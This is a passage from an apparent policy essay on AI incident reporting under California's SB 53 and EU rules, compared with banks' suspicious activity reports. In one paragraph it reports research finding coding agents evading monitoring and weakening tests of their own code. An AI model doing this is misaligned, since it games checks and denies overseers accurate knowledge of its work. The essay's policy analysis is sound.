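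European fines could change that calculation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so the same odds give an expected penalty of up to $12 million. That might prompt defensive reports about borderline cases, especially since the EU's categories are broader. But there are so few of these developers that officials can call a company to ask what a vague report means, which they could never do for millions of SARs.

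The deadline in California starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models will have less to report. It is much harder for banks to avoid reporting this way because the SAR rule covers what they have "reason to suspect", and regulators fine them for inadequate monitoring even if nobody proves that a particular payment was criminal. Large developers must explain how they identify serious incidents in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, but they decide how closely to look for them.

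A wider definition would bring in more near misses, but combined with fines as large as those banks face, it could also lead companies to file too many reports, as banks do. Researchers found severe evasion of monitoring in about 1.9% of coding agents' public sessions. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day and had to report each case would file about 70,000 reports a year. Most would describe an agent that weakened a test of its own code, and officials might easily overlook the few that mattered.

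Regular summaries would avoid much of this. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Like a bank's report of a large cash deposit, a scheduled summary doesn't require the sender to admit that something is wrong, and officials can easily tell if it doesn't arrive. If developers also had to count near misses by type in these summaries and describe the worst, the state could learn about them without a separate report on each.

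From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Individual filings are confidential, so this should be the public's first official information on how developers use the system. A count near zero could mean that serious incidents are rare, that few meet the definition, or that developers aren't reporting them. The office also accepts incident reports from the public, and if these described serious events that no developer had reported, underreporting would be the likelier explanation. But the law requires the office to review only the developers' reports, and leaves review of the public's reports optional.
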